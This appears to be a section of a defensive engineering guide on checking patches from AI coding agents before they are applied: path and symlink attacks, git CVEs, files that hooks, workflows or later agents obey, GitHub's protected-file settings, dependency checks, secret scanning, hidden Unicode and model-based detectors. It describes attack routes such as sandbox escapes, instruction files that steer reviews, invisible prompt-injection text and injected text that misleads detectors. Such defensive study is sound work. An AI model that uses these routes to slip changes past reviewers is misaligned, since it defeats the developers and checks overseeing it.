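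Only the final comparison checks what was actually written to disk. It must cover ignored files and the area around the checkout, because a file written outside the checkout would not appear in the repository's own list. Making everything outside the checkout read-only adds protection, because any write there then fails with an error.

### A four-entry patch

Suppose a user asks an agent to correct the rounding of prices in a shop program. The base commit already contains a link named `Cache`, which points to a shared folder outside the repository. Step 1 produces this list, shown here with shortened, invented hashes and ordinary spacing:

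```
:000000 100644 0000000 4f5a6b7 A  cache/rates.json
:000000 120000 0000000 9e8d7c6 A  docs/latest
:100644 100644 1a2b3c4 5d6e7f8 M  src/prices.py
:100644 100755 ab12cd3 ab12cd3 M  tools/report.py
```

Each line gives the old mode, the new mode, the hashes of the old and new contents, a letter for the kind of change, and the path. `A` means added and `M` means modified. The mode `000000` means no entry existed.

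`src/prices.py` was an ordinary file and still is. Its path has no unusual parts, and `src` is a real folder, so the entry passes. Later checks cover whether the new rounding is right.

`tools/report.py` has the same hash before and after the patch, so its contents have not changed. Only its file mode has changed, so the system can now run it as a program. The task did not require this change, so the gate escalates the entry with a request for a reason. There may be a good one, such as a test that runs the script directly.

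The link from the earlier example, `docs/latest`, has the target `../../shared/notes.md`. The checker starts in `docs`, the folder that contains the link. The first `..` leads to the repository root and the second leads out of it, so the gate refuses the entry.

The gate also refuses `cache/rates.json`, which looks like the safest of the four, because in the comparison spelling `cache` matches the existing link `Cache`. On a typical Mac, the two names refer to the same entry, so a program that saves `cache/rates.json` may write into the shared folder. On Linux, `git apply` would accept the patch entry, because the repository has no entry named `cache` and Hamano's code looks up existing links according to the repository's setting for ignoring case, which is normally off on Linux. If the link had been spelled `cache`, Git would have refused the whole patch in step 1.

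The gate should send back the whole patch with all three findings, without applying the entries that passed, because the agent tested the four changes together and `src/prices.py` may need the rates file. Suppose the agent then removes the link, moves the rates to `data/rates.json` and explains that `tools/report.py` needs the executable bit because a test runs it. Once a person approves that bit, the disposable checkout should show exactly one new file, one edited file and one changed mode. If there is a fourth change, the gate refuses the patch again.

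### What `git apply` refuses by default

Git's manual states that `git apply` rejects a patch that affects files outside the working area as "a mistake (or a mischief)". The option `--unsafe-paths` turns off this protection, but has no effect when combined with `--index` or `--cached`. A tool that always applies patches with `--index` therefore keeps the protection even if someone adds `--unsafe-paths` by accident.

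The `--index` option also makes Git stop if a file on disk differs from the version in the index, which would mean that the checkout was not clean. Without this option, Git ignores the submodule commit named in the patch and checks only whether the submodule's folder exists, so the result could differ from what the reviewer approved.

Two `git apply` behaviours can leave a patch only partly applied. By default, Git applies nothing if any hunk fails to fit, but `--reject` makes it apply the hunks that fit and save the rest in separate files. When `git apply` runs from a subfolder of the repository, it ignores any paths in the patch outside that subfolder. An applier should avoid `--reject` and always run from the repository root.

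### Past flaws in programs that apply patches

These protections have failed before. Hamano's 2015 change made Git refuse to write beyond a link, and its tests included a patch that creates a link and then adds a file beneath it. Steinhardt (2023) reported in *apply* that a patch could still bypass the check by creating the link itself, in a way the original tests had not covered. The patch could then write files anywhere the user running Git had permission to. He traced the flaw back to at least version 2.9.0.

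Steinhardt's fix adds a second check just before Git writes each file. CVE Program's *CVE-2023-23946* lists version 2.39.2 as the fixed release in what was then the newest series, with fixes for older series back to 2.30.8. The workaround for users who could not update was to inspect patches before applying them and avoid any that create a symbolic link and then a file whose path goes through it.

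The November 2026 releases fixed two more faults that matter when applying patches. One was in the handling of binary patches, which carry non-text files such as images. Git limited the size of the patch it received but not its size after unpacking, so a small patch could expand past the limit and crash `git apply`. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, republishes the official record, which rates the flaw as medium severity. A crash does little harm if the gate rejects the patch whenever `git apply` fails.

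The other fault was in the code that merges three versions of a file. According to CIRCL's record, a small file could make Git write past the end of the memory it had reserved, which at least crashes the program and may do worse. Any command that merges text this way could trigger the fault, including `git am --3way`, which GitHub's write job uses to apply an agent's patches. On a server that tests whether branches can merge, opening a pull request could trigger it before anyone had reviewed the request.

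Git 2.56.1 contains both fixes, as do updates to the older series back to 2.50.2. When Help Net Security reported the releases on 11 November, GitHub had updated its main site, but GitHub Actions was still due to receive the new version. Programs that bundle their own copy of Git need a separate update. An applier should therefore record the version of Git it runs and refuse to start if that version lacks the fixes.

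GNU `patch`, an older program that also applies patch files, has had similar faults. CVE-2015-1196 allowed a crafted patch to write outside the intended folder through a symbolic link, and CVE-2019-13636 covers other errors in how versions up to 2.7.6 handled these links. CVE-2018-1000156 was worse because it allowed a patch file to run commands. The program passed edits in an old script format to a separate text editor, which ran any commands the script contained.

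Replacing Git with a library does not avoid the problem. Docker attributes the go-git flaw with crafted names to missing checks that Git had added years earlier. Docker's *CVE-2026-71556* describes another flaw, in which go-git rejected paths that looked dangerous as text, such as those containing `..` or `.git`, but followed links that already existed in the working folder. A harmless-looking path could therefore lead into the repository's own settings. The fix checks every part of the path for links, including the last. Debian's *CVE-2026-71556* lists the corrected versions as 5.19.2 and 6.0.0-alpha.5.

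### Closing the gap between check and write

Even a correct check can be out of date by the time the applier writes. Suppose the checker finds that `docs` is a real folder, but another process replaces it with a symbolic link before the applier opens `docs/guide.md`. The applier then writes the file somewhere else. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The risk is greater in a shared folder, where an agent may still be running while the host saves files.

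An applier that writes files itself can close the gap by having the operating system check the path in the same call that opens the file, so it doesn't rely on an earlier check. Linux has had a call for this, `openat2`, since version 5.6. The applier gives it an open folder and a path relative to that folder. With the setting `RESOLVE_BENEATH`, the call fails if any part of the path would lead out of the folder. With `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS`, it fails if any part of the path is a symbolic link.

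The older `O_NOFOLLOW` flag rejects a link only in the last part of the path, so it is not enough by itself. On systems without `openat2`, a program can open the path one part at a time, using `openat` with `O_NOFOLLOW` for each folder and then for the file. macOS has a flag, `O_NOFOLLOW_ANY`, that rejects links anywhere in the path. Go programs can use `os.Root`, available since Go 1.24, which follows links that stay inside a chosen folder and blocks those that lead out.

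The program should also open the parent folder safely before it deletes or renames a file or creates a link. It should then use calls such as `unlinkat`, `renameat` and `symlinkat`, which act on a name inside that open folder. None of these calls detects a hard link to a file outside the repository, which is another reason to start from a fresh checkout.

`git apply` has no option to use `openat2`. Git checks the path for symbolic links in one step and writes the file in another, and Steinhardt's second check shortens the interval between the two without removing it. A team that applies patches with Git therefore needs a checkout that no other process can change while the command runs.

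## Checking files that other programs will run or obey

A patch can change only ordinary files inside the repository and still make a command run on a developer's machine. Editors, Git, package managers and test runners look for files with particular names and act on their contents, often without prompting the developer. Later agents also act on the instruction files they load. The sandbox can't protect against any of this because the patch has already left it.

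In July 2026, Pillar Security reported that four coding agents (Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity) could escape their sandboxes, in part by writing files that trusted programs outside the sandbox later ran, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*.

Nearly all source code runs eventually, but some files can take effect before anyone chooses to run the program. A change to `src/prices.py` takes effect when someone runs the program, but a change to the editor's settings may take effect when a reviewer opens the folder to read the patch. The gate should therefore check for such files before anyone opens the changed project in an editor, installs its packages or starts its tests.

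### Which program acts on which file

| Files | Program that trusts them | When a change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Git hooks in a tracked folder, such as `.githooks/` or `.husky/` | Git | At the next commit, checkout, merge or push, for developers who use that folder |
| Automated-build workflows in `.github/workflows/` | GitHub Actions | At the event the workflow names, which may be the push of the agent's branch |
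| Editor settings, such as `.vscode/` or `.cursor/` | The editor and its extensions | When someone opens the folder and trusts it |
| Development-container settings in `.devcontainer/` | The editor or container tool | When someone builds or starts the container |
| Package manifests and lockfiles | The package manager | At the next installation |
| Build scripts and test settings, such as `Makefile`, `setup.py` or `conftest.py` | The build tool or test runner | At the next build or test run |
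| Code-ownership rules in `CODEOWNERS` | GitHub | At the next pull request after the merge |
| Agent instruction files, such as `AGENTS.md` | Later agents and automated reviewers | At the agent's next session, or during review of the patch |

A Git hook is a script that Git runs at a fixed point, such as just before a commit. Git normally keeps hooks in `.git/hooks`, which the path checks already stop a patch from changing. But teams that share hooks often store them in a tracked folder and set Git's `core.hooksPath` option to that folder. Once a developer has done this, Git runs any later version of those scripts. If one of them is a checkout hook, switching to the agent's branch runs it.

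Workflows can also run before a merge. For an ordinary `pull_request` event, GitHub Actions uses the workflow file from the proposed change. The `pull_request_target` event uses the version already in the repository, but it gives the job access to the repository's secrets, which is dangerous if the job then runs code from the pull request. By default, everyone with write access to a repository can trigger workflows. In June, GitHub (2026) introduced rules that restrict which users, roles and apps can trigger them, and which events can start a run. With these rules, an owner can let an applier push a branch without letting it start a build. The owner can first use a trial mode to see what the rules would block.

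The `initializeCommand` setting in a development-container configuration runs on the host, though a reviewer may assume that everything in the configuration runs inside the container. Reviewers may also overlook `conftest.py`, which the Python test runner pytest loads while it is still collecting tests. Code in that file runs even if every test in the folder is harmless.

Agent instruction files can influence the review of the patch that changes them. In June, GitHub (2026) made Copilot code review read `AGENTS.md` from the top of the repository. A month later, GitHub (2026) announced that teams could try out new instructions on a feature branch before merging them, and that the reviewer would also read `REVIEW.md`, `GEMINI.md` and `CLAUDE.md`. An agent's patch might, for example, add a line to `AGENTS.md` that tells reviewers to skip generated code in `src/api/`. The line may be sensible,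 but the automated review of that patch may then skip the folder. A gate should run the automated review with the instruction files from the base commit. If the review tool can't do that, the team should not count its result on a patch that changes those files.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* takes the strictest position on these files. Its red team (staff who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses) wants tools to block all agent writes to agent configuration files, including those inside the project folder, with no option for the user to approve them. Only a person editing by hand may change these files. The red team wants this because agent hooks and the commands that start local MCP servers often run outside the sandbox, and because one poisoned hook setting in a repository can affect everyone who clones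 it.

That rule suits an agent working directly in a developer's folder, where a changed setting takes effect as soon as the agent saves it. In an exported patch, the same edit has no effect until someone applies the patch or checks out the branch, so a person has time to read it. A team can reasonably accept such edits after a separate approval, as long as nothing loads the files before then. If a build or automated review starts as soon as the branch appears, NVIDIA's stricter rule is safer.

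### GitHub's protected files

GitHub Agentic Workflows has a fixed check for protected files, which a patch may not change without special approval. This check is separate from the model that scans for threats. GitHub's *Threat Detection* gives three reasons for it: a changed manifest can alter what third-party code people install, a changed workflow can leak secrets or skip security checks, and a changed instruction file can redirect the agent on its next run.

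By default, GitHub protects:

- package manifests and many lockfiles, by name, anywhere in the repository;
- `CODEOWNERS`, and `DESIGN.md`, which holds lasting design guidance for coding agents;
- the instruction files of the agent in use, such as `CLAUDE.md` and `.claude/` for Claude;
- `.github/`, `.agents/`, `.githooks/`, `.husky/` and any other top-level folder whose name starts with a dot;
- common documents such as `README.md` and `CHANGELOG.md`, because agents often load them as context.

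The rule about dots covers the settings folders of tools that did not exist when GitHub wrote the list. The owner then chooses what happens when a patch changes a protected file:

| Policy | What the write job does |
|---|---|
| `request_review` | Opens the pull request and submits a review that requests changes and lists the protected files |
| `blocked` | Refuses the patch and reports the files concerned |
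| `fallback-to-issue` | Opens an issue so that a person can inspect the change and apply it by hand |
| `allowed` | Applies no restriction |

The settings reference and the table in *Threat Detection* both list `request_review` as the current default, but GitHub's page on pull requests still describes the older default, `blocked`. For anyone who set up a workflow relying on that page, a patch they expect to fail now reaches the server as a branch, where other programs can read it. Operators who want such patches refused have to set `blocked` in the configuration.

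The default also does not guarantee that a human approves the merge. *Threat Detection* states that a human must approve first, but GitHub warns elsewhere that a review request does not prove that the repository's rules enforce human approval. The job withholds any automatic merge it was configured to make, but someone with write access may still be able to merge by hand, because a request for changes stops a merge only where the branch's rules require reviews. If an owner lets an agent submit reviews without restricting the type of review, the agent may also submit an approval.

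A rule in the repository's settings closes this gap. Since November 2025, GitHub (2025) has let owners require approvals from named teams for particular files and folders, and its example requires two approvals for workflow files. A patch can't change these settings, but it can change `CODEOWNERS`, which also assigns reviewers by path, because that file is in the repository.

GitHub's `fallback-to-issue` policy keeps the change out of a pull request until a person acts, but GitHub's page on pull requests is inconsistent about whether the job pushes the branch before then. Under the `blocked` policy, the failure notice includes a setting that an operator can paste in to switch to `fallback-to-issue`. The operator should read the refused change before doing so.

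The published list omits `Makefile`, `conftest.py` and `REVIEW.md`, which Copilot code review now follows. Its rule for names that start with a dot covers only top-level folders, so it misses `.vscode/` in a subfolder that a developer opens on its own. It also misses single files such as `.cursorrules`, which Cursor's agent obeys, and `.npmrc`, which can make the package manager npm download packages from a different server. Because GitHub picks the instruction files to match the agent in use, an operator should test whether a Copilot agent can change `CLAUDE.md`, which a colleague's Claude Code will later read.

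Owners can remove names from the protected set with an `exclude` list, for example to let a release workflow update `CHANGELOG.md`. GitHub doesn't describe a way to add names, so a team that wants to protect its `Makefile` needs its own check or a list of permitted files.

### A list of forbidden files or a list of permitted ones

Once an owner sets `allowed-files`, GitHub's setting for permitted files, every file in the patch must match at least one of its patterns. The job rejects the patch if any file doesn't match, even an ordinary source file. A patch must also pass the separate protected-file check, so listing `package.json` as permitted doesn't lift its protection. To do that, the owner must either set the protected-file policy to `allowed`, which lifts protection from every file, or list `package.json` under `exclude`, which is narrower and usually better.

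Protected manifests match by name at any depth, but the permitted pattern `package.json` matches only the file at the top of the repository. The pattern `**/package.json` matches files of that name in any directory.

The rounding task in the shop program now also includes adding a test. The agent returns a patch that changes `src/prices.py`, `tests/test_prices.py`, `pyproject.toml` and `Makefile`. The patch adds a package for decimal arithmetic to `pyproject.toml` and a command to the test target in `Makefile`.

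GitHub's protected list catches `pyproject.toml` because it is a Python manifest. It omits the `Makefile`, so the new command would run the next time a developer typed `make test`. A list that permits only `src/prices.py` and `tests/test_prices.py` catches both. But it would also refuse a good patch if the fault turned out to be in `src/money.py`, which the list's author had never opened. Someone would then have to widen the list and run the task again.

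A list of permitted files suits narrow, repeated jobs, such as updating translations or writing release notes, because the owner can name the files once and treat any other change as suspect. Open-ended work such as fixing bugs suits a list of forbidden files, because nobody knows in advance which source files need to change. For most repositories, a broad permitted list combined with protected files works well. In the shop program, permitting `src/**` and `tests/**` would leave the agent free to find the fault while blocking changes to the `Makefile`. These patterns would also allow a new `tests/conftest.py`, so the team should check for that name separately.

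Whichever list a team uses, a person has to write it before the run and store it outside the agent's reach. A list of permitted files that the agent proposes, perhaps in its plan, can be useful to the reviewer, but it can't restrict the agent, because the agent can include any file it plans to change.

### Files that the agent tested but did not export

GitHub's `exclude` and `excluded-files` settings are easy to confuse. Listing a file under `exclude` in the protected-file settings removes its protection but keeps it in the patch, while listing it under `excluded-files` removes it from the patch. GitHub's example for `excluded-files` is `**/*.lock` and `dist/**`.

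The agent's tests ran with these files in place, so a patch that leaves them out can fail even though the tests passed. Suppose the shop program's manifest accepts any 2.x version of a date library, and its lockfile, `uv.lock`, fixes the version at 2.3. The agent wants to use a function added in version 2.4, so it updates the lockfile, installs 2.4 and calls the function. All its tests pass. The export then drops `uv.lock`, and the patch contains only the new call. The lockfile in the real repository still fixes the version at 2.3, so the program fails when it reaches that call.

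The agent tested one set of files (the tested tree) and the applier would produce another (the applied tree), even though nobody lied or made a mistake in the code. The same mismatch happens with `dist/**` if the tests use freshly built files while the repository keeps the old ones. It can also happen without any exclusion, because Git ignores the folders where package managers put installed packages. If an agent installs a package by hand without adding it to the manifest, its tests pass in the sandbox and fail everywhere else.

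A gate can detect changes missing from the exported patch by having the host list every file that changed in the agent's checkout and compare that list with the patch. The gate should show the reviewer any changed file that the patch omits. This comparison won't reveal packages installed in ignored folders, so the gate also has to apply the exported patch to the base commit, do a fresh install of its packages and rerun the tests.

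Excluded files skip the protected-file and permitted-file checks, so a clean result from those checks covers only part of what the agent tested. Owners should check that their exclusion patterns match the files they intend. For example, `**/*.lock` covers `uv.lock` and `yarn.lock` but not npm's `package-lock.json`.

Excluding lockfiles from a patch is often a mistake. A team that doesn't want an agent to change dependencies should reject the patch if the lockfile has changed, so that someone learns the agent needed a different version. If the team does want the change, the patch should include the lockfile.

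### Reviewing a new dependency

A single line that adds a package to a manifest may bring in more code than the rest of the patch. It also carries a risk specific to language models, which sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can publish a package under such a name and wait for someone to install it.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, checking whether the packages they named existed. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models did not exist. The researchers then reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. In 43% of cases, the same name came back every time. This consistency matters more to an attacker than the overall rate, because it shows which names are worth registering.

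Those models are older than today's agents, and they wrote code without trying to install anything. An agent in a sandbox learns that a package doesn't exist when the installation fails, unless someone has already registered the name. The evidence from 2026 is more reassuring, but there is much less of it. The agents in Dhuri's package test left the invented package alone, but he had planted its name in their material, so the result doesn't show how often current models invent names on their own.

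The reviewer should first ask whether the task needs a new package at all. The shop program doesn't, because Python's standard library already includes decimal arithmetic. If the package is justified, the gate can answer most of the remaining questions by machine:

1. **Does the package exist?** Look up the exact name and version in the registry that the project uses. If either is missing, refuse the patch. If both exist, carry on, because an attacker may have registered an invented name.
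2. **Who publishes it?** Check the publisher, the date of the first release and the source repository that the package links to. Escalate a package that is only days old, has a name close to a popular one or recently changed owners. Where the registry offers a signed record of which source code and build produced the package, check that it points to the expected project.
3. **Does it run code on installation?** An npm package can declare scripts for the package manager to run before or after installation. A Python package supplied as source code can run its own build code. Inspect the package without installing it, and escalate any that needs such a step.
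4. **Does the lockfile match the manifest?** Run the package manager's own check. `npm ci` stops if the two files disagree, and `uv lock --check` reports an outdated lockfile. Then confirm that each new entry comes from the expected registry and that its hash matches the registry's record.

These checks should run on a disposable machine without credentials, because even working out a Python package's dependencies can run code from the package. For a trial installation, npm's `--ignore-scripts` option stops installation scripts from running, and pip's `--only-binary :all:` blocks packages that need building from source. Neither option makes the package safe to use, because its code still runs when the tests import it.

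The fourth check has two parts because a lockfile can agree with the manifest and still be wrong. It may list the right name and version but give a download address on an unfamiliar server and the hash of the file served there. The package manager would then install that file because it matches the hash.

The gate also has to run the same checks on every new entry in the lockfile, since one package may depend on dozens of others that the manifest doesn't name. The reviewer should see a list of added, removed and changed packages rather than thousands of lines of lockfile. If the agent added one package but the list shows forty unrelated upgrades, it is simplest to send the patch back and ask for only that addition.

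## Scanning for secrets, hidden text and hostile code

A patch can stay inside the repository, avoid every protected file and still contain a password, a security hole or a line that compiles differently from how it looks. Automated scans should check the host's stored copy of the bundle for these faults before a person reads the patch, because people overlook them in a long change and some are invisible on screen.

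### Credentials in the patch, the report and the log

An agent can leak a credential by accident. It may copy an access token into a test to make the test pass, quote a database URL that contains a password in the report, or print its environment variables while debugging. The printed variables appear only in the log, so a scan of the patch alone would miss them. The scan should cover the patch, report and log, along with every commit and commit message.

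Secret scanners search for known key formats, such as the fixed prefixes many companies put on their keys, and for long strings that look too random to be words or code. Format matches are usually right. Searching for random-looking strings causes more false alarms, because hashes and test data look random too. Neither method finds a short password made of ordinary words.

The host can do better than a general scanner because it can search the bundle for the exact credentials it placed in the sandbox. It can also search for common encodings, such as Base64, and refuse any match. GitHub warns that an agent misled by injected text could encode secrets in issues, pull requests and comments. An exact search won't find a key that the agent has split up or encrypted, so the best protection is still to keep credentials out of the sandbox.

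GitHub's pipeline applies fixed rules that remove secrets from the agent's output. GitHub also shows owners how to add TruffleHog, a secret scanner. One of GitHub's examples scans the whole folder of files prepared for the threat scan, while another scans only the patch. Owners should scan the whole folder, because scanning only the patch misses the text of the proposed pull request, which is in a separate file, `agent_output.json`.

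When a scanner finds a credential, the gate should refuse the bundle and report the credential's location without repeating its value. Someone then has to revoke the credential, because deleting the line leaves copies in the log and in storage.

### Code that displays in a different order

Unicode includes invisible characters that change the direction of text, so that Hebrew or Arabic can appear beside English. Boucher and Anderson's *Trojan Source*, disclosed in 2021 and presented at a security conference in 2023, showed that these characters can make source code look different to a human reader than to a compiler.

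A compiler reads characters in the order the file stores them, and it usually accepts any character inside a comment or a text string. An editor rearranges the same characters for display, which can make a comment appear to end in a different place. In one of Boucher and Anderson's Python examples, a function appears to contain a comment followed by a line that subtracts 50 from a bank balance of 100. In the stored file, the comment ends just before the word `return`, so Python leaves the function before the subtraction and the balance stays at 100. Boucher and Anderson built working examples in 12 languages.

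The detector only has to search for nine characters, U+202A to U+202E and U+2066 to U+2069. Boucher and Anderson suggest that compilers ban them, or at least any that lack a matching closing character within the same comment or string. A gate can refuse all nine outside translation files, because a program that needs one can write it as a visible code such as `\u202E`. The scan should also cover commands in the log and report, because the same trick could make an approval prompt display a different command from the one that will run, as *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) points out.

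When Boucher and Anderson tested editors and code hosts in October 2021, GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket all displayed the misleading version in Chrome, Firefox and Edge, as did the editor Visual Studio Code. At the end of that month, GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) announced a banner on files that contain direction characters. In May 2025, GitHub (2025) announced a warning for hidden Unicode text more generally, and noted that Visual Studio Code highlights such characters by default. These measures only warn the reader, so the gate still has to reject code that contains such characters.

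### Invisible characters and lookalike letters

Some invisible characters change what code does without reordering the text. If one sits between the two symbols that close a comment, the compiler treats the comment as still open and skips the code below it. Invisible characters can also carry instructions to a language model, which processes the stored text rather than the display. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tested five models on such instructions and found, across 8,308 outputs, that giving a model tools raised its compliance by orders of magnitude. A patch could therefore contain instructions, invisible to people, for a model that reviews it or for a later agent.

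A short list of known characters is not enough to catch invisible text. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) examined all 235 characters that Unicode classes as "control" or "format" and found 130 that were invisible in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file. A scanner should flag both classes, except for tabs and line endings, along with the few invisible characters that Unicode puts in other classes, such as variation selectors and Hangul fillers. Emoji and some scripts need a few of these characters, so documentation and translations may need exceptions.

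*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the raw bytes with a normalised version, logging every character that normalisation drops, and displaying invisible characters as visible codes. A gate should do this before any model reads the patch. If it finds such characters, it should refuse the patch rather than clean it, as it does with unusual paths.

Lookalike letters are visible, so a scan for hidden characters misses them. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer project curl, describes a case in *Detecting malicious Unicode* (2025). A contributor replaced an ordinary letter with an identical-looking Unicode letter, and no reviewer or automated job noticed, according to Slashdot's *Curl Warns GitHub About 'Malicious Unicode' Security Issue*. In a web address, such a swap leads to a different site. GitHub's new warning about hidden text did not flag the letter, though Gitea, another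 code host, already highlighted it. Stenberg added an automated job that checks every non-English character sequence in curl's repository. GitHub told him it was working on a fix, and operators can open a test pull request to see what it flags now.

The same swap works in function names. Boucher and Anderson defined two functions that both appeared to be called `sayHello`, one with a Cyrillic letter in place of the H, and the trick worked in 10 of the 12 languages they tested. The Rust compiler accepted the code but warned about it.

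For most projects, the simplest detector is a rule that code outside a list of exempt files may contain only ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and symbols. Where programmers write names in other scripts, the scanner can flag any name that mixes scripts and compare new names with the Unicode Consortium's lists of confusable characters, which *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) describes. Neither rule catches a capital I in place of a small l, as in a fake PayPal address from 2000, because both letters are ASCII. The gate should also show the reviewer every new web domain in the patch, in a typeface that distinguishes these two letters.

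### Changes that the diff view leaves out

Many reviewers read a patch on a web page that doesn't display all of it. GitHub collapses very large changes and files that the repository marks as generated. The marks are set in `.gitattributes`, which a patch can edit. The attribute `linguist-generated` collapses a file on GitHub, and `-diff` makes Git report that a file changed without showing the changed lines. An agent that marks a folder as generated to keep the diff tidy may hide its own edits to that folder.

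The gate should escalate any change to `.gitattributes` and generate the diff itself with `git diff --text --no-textconv --no-ext-diff`, which prints the changed lines whatever the attributes specify. It should also tell the reviewer which files the web page collapses. When reading Python, reviewers should avoid hiding whitespace changes, because indentation determines which lines belong to a condition.

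Binary files are harder to review because a diff has no readable lines to show. Git treats a file as binary if it finds a zero byte near the beginning, so one stray zero byte can hide a source file's changes from an ordinary diff. A file's name can also mislead. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* gives the example of a Linux program renamed to end in `.txt`. A checker can identify most formats from their first few bytes and compare the result with the file's name. The gate should refuse programs, archives and any source file containing a zero byte, unless the task calls for them.

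Minified files are code from which a tool has removed spaces and meaningful names to make downloads smaller. They often put thousands of characters on one line, so a limit on line length finds most of them. The host can rebuild such a file from the reviewed source on a disposable machine and compare its hash with that of the agent's copy. If the hashes match, the reviewer needs to read only the source. If they differ, the gate should refuse the agent's copy, and the team can generate the file from the approved source in its own build.

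### Static analysis of the changed code

Static analysis examines code without running it. Some tools look for risky patterns, while others trace data through a program, for example from a search box to a database query, where an attacker's text might run as a command.

The gate should analyse the whole repository before and after the patch and report only the new findings. If it looked only at changed lines, it could miss the effect of a deletion. For example, if an agent removes the line that makes a customer's search text safe, the database query further down becomes dangerous even though the patch did not touch it.

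Developers soon ignore an analyser that is often wrong, so a team can begin by showing findings as advice and let a rule block patches only after it has proved reliable in that repository. A person who dismisses a finding should give a reason, and the dismissal should apply only to that finding. In many analysers, a comment in the code can also switch off a rule. An agent can write such comments, so the gate should report every new one.

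A language model can help separate a static analyser's real alarms from its false ones. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) found that the best method classified alarms in an industrial dataset with an accuracy of 0.93 to 0.94, enough to replace at least one round of manual checking. But the model's answers vary between runs, and sorting alarms can't find a flaw that the analyser missed.

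Static analysis can miss many vulnerabilities. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, ran the standard security queries of CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, on 21 vulnerable changes and found none of the flaws. Nearly half of the 31 changes in the wider comparison lacked a necessary check, such as whether a user owns a record. A missing check leaves no line of code for a pattern to match. Static analysis is still worth running for the familiar mistakes it catches, but a clean result is weak evidence that no checks are missing.

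### How many flagged patches are bad

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when bad patches are rare. Suppose that 1 patch in 200 is bad, and that a detector flags 90% of bad patches and 5% of good ones. Among 20,000 patches, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad patches | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good patches | 995 | 18,905 | 19,900 |
| All patches | 1,085 | 18,915 | 20,000 |

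Only 90 of the 1,085 flagged patches are bad, or about 1 in 12. A reviewer who has dismissed eleven false alarms may well dismiss the next flag too. The detector is still useful because a flagged patch is about 17 times as likely to be bad as an average one.

Reducing false alarms raises the share of flags that are right far more than catching the last few bad patches does. If the detector caught all 100 bad patches but still flagged 5% of good ones, 9.1% of its flags would be right. If it still caught 90 but flagged only 0.5% of good patches, 47% would be right.

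Accuracy alone is misleading, because a detector that never flagged anything would classify 99.5% of these patches correctly. Anyone choosing a detector needs its detection rate and false-alarm rate separately, to work out how it would perform given their own share of bad patches.

### GitHub's threat detection

The threat scan in GitHub Agentic Workflows uses a model by default. The model receives the workflow's task, the outputs the agent has requested (such as comments and pull requests) and the patch. The task helps it distinguish changes the workflow called for from suspicious ones.

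It answers three yes-or-no questions, in a fixed format with a list of reasons:

- `prompt_injection`: does the material contain instructions meant to manipulate a model?
- `secret_leak`: does it expose a key, password or other credential?
- `malicious_patch`: does the patch add a vulnerability, a hidden way in or another suspicious change?

If any answer is yes, the workflow fails and GitHub blocks all the outputs. According to GitHub's page on the detector, the workflow also stops when the detector fails, for instance because of a network error, but the settings reference describes a milder response. If the detector reports a warning rather than a threat, the pull request still opens, but the write job submits a review requesting changes, with the reason and a link to the logs.

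By default, the detector uses the same AI engine as the agent. A model that introduced a flaw because it got a security rule wrong may make the same mistake when it checks the patch. The owner can choose another engine with one setting, though two models may still miss some of the same flaws.

The detector also has to read text that may contain prompt injection. An instruction that misled the agent may survive in a code comment or the pull request description and mislead the detector too. Chen and colleagues restricted what their review model could retrieve and barred it from running repository code, but they list prompt injection as a remaining risk. A gate can limit the damage by giving the detector no credentials and no tools that change anything. It should also never let a "safe" verdict from the detector override a fixed rule, so that injected text can't undo a refusal by the secret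 scanner.

Owners can add their own steps before or after the model, or turn the model off and run only those steps. One of GitHub's examples runs the static analyser Semgrep on a folder that holds the patch as a text file, but rules for a particular language need the patched source files. Another adds Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as "safe" or "unsafe", and passes the output if the answer contains the word "safe". Because "unsafe" also contains "safe", the step would pass everything that Llama Guard rejected. GitHub points readers to a fuller version of that example, but the error shows why a team should test every detector with a sample that it should reject.

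### Measured performance of model reviewers

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark of 89 vulnerable pull requests and 50 sound ones, many of them based on real security fixes that the researchers had undone or left incomplete. They recorded in advance which flaw a reviewer should find in each case, so they could tell whether a reviewer blocked a change because of that flaw or for an unrelated reason.

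CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, blocked 24 of the 31 vulnerable changes it received but identified the actual flaw in only 16. It identified none of the seven flaws for which the evidence lay outside the changed files. A developer who fixed what CodeRabbit had reported could resubmit the patch with the actual vulnerability still in it.

The researchers' own system, PRGuard, first gathers related code from the repository, then proposes a flaw, and then uses a separate model call to test the proposal against the code. With a DeepSeek model, it blocked 22 of the same 31 changes. It also named the flaw in 22, though not in exactly the same ones, because it named at least one flaw without blocking the change. The comparison favours PRGuard somewhat, because an earlier run of it with another model had discovered 12 of the 31 flaws. The larger tests exclude those 12:

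| Reviewer | Vulnerable changes blocked | Sound changes wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| PRGuard with GPT-5.5 | 43 of 63 (68%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| PRGuard with DeepSeek v4-pro | 49 of 63 (78%) | 4 of 50 (8%) |

If 1 patch in 200 were bad, about 1 in 21 of the DeepSeek version's flags would be correct at its benchmark rates. Its false-alarm rate may be lower on everyday patches, because the sound changes in the benchmark all concern security-sensitive code. CodeRabbit wrongly blocked none of six sound changes, but six is too few to estimate a rate.

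*PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) tested six combinations of reviewing tool and model on 208 planted attacks. When each attack arrived as a single change, the combinations detected between 42% and 79% of them, but the study did not measure false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested five models and found that they often rejected correct code, and that more elaborate prompts could make this worse. A team that rewrites its detector's prompt should therefore retest the detector on patches known to be good.

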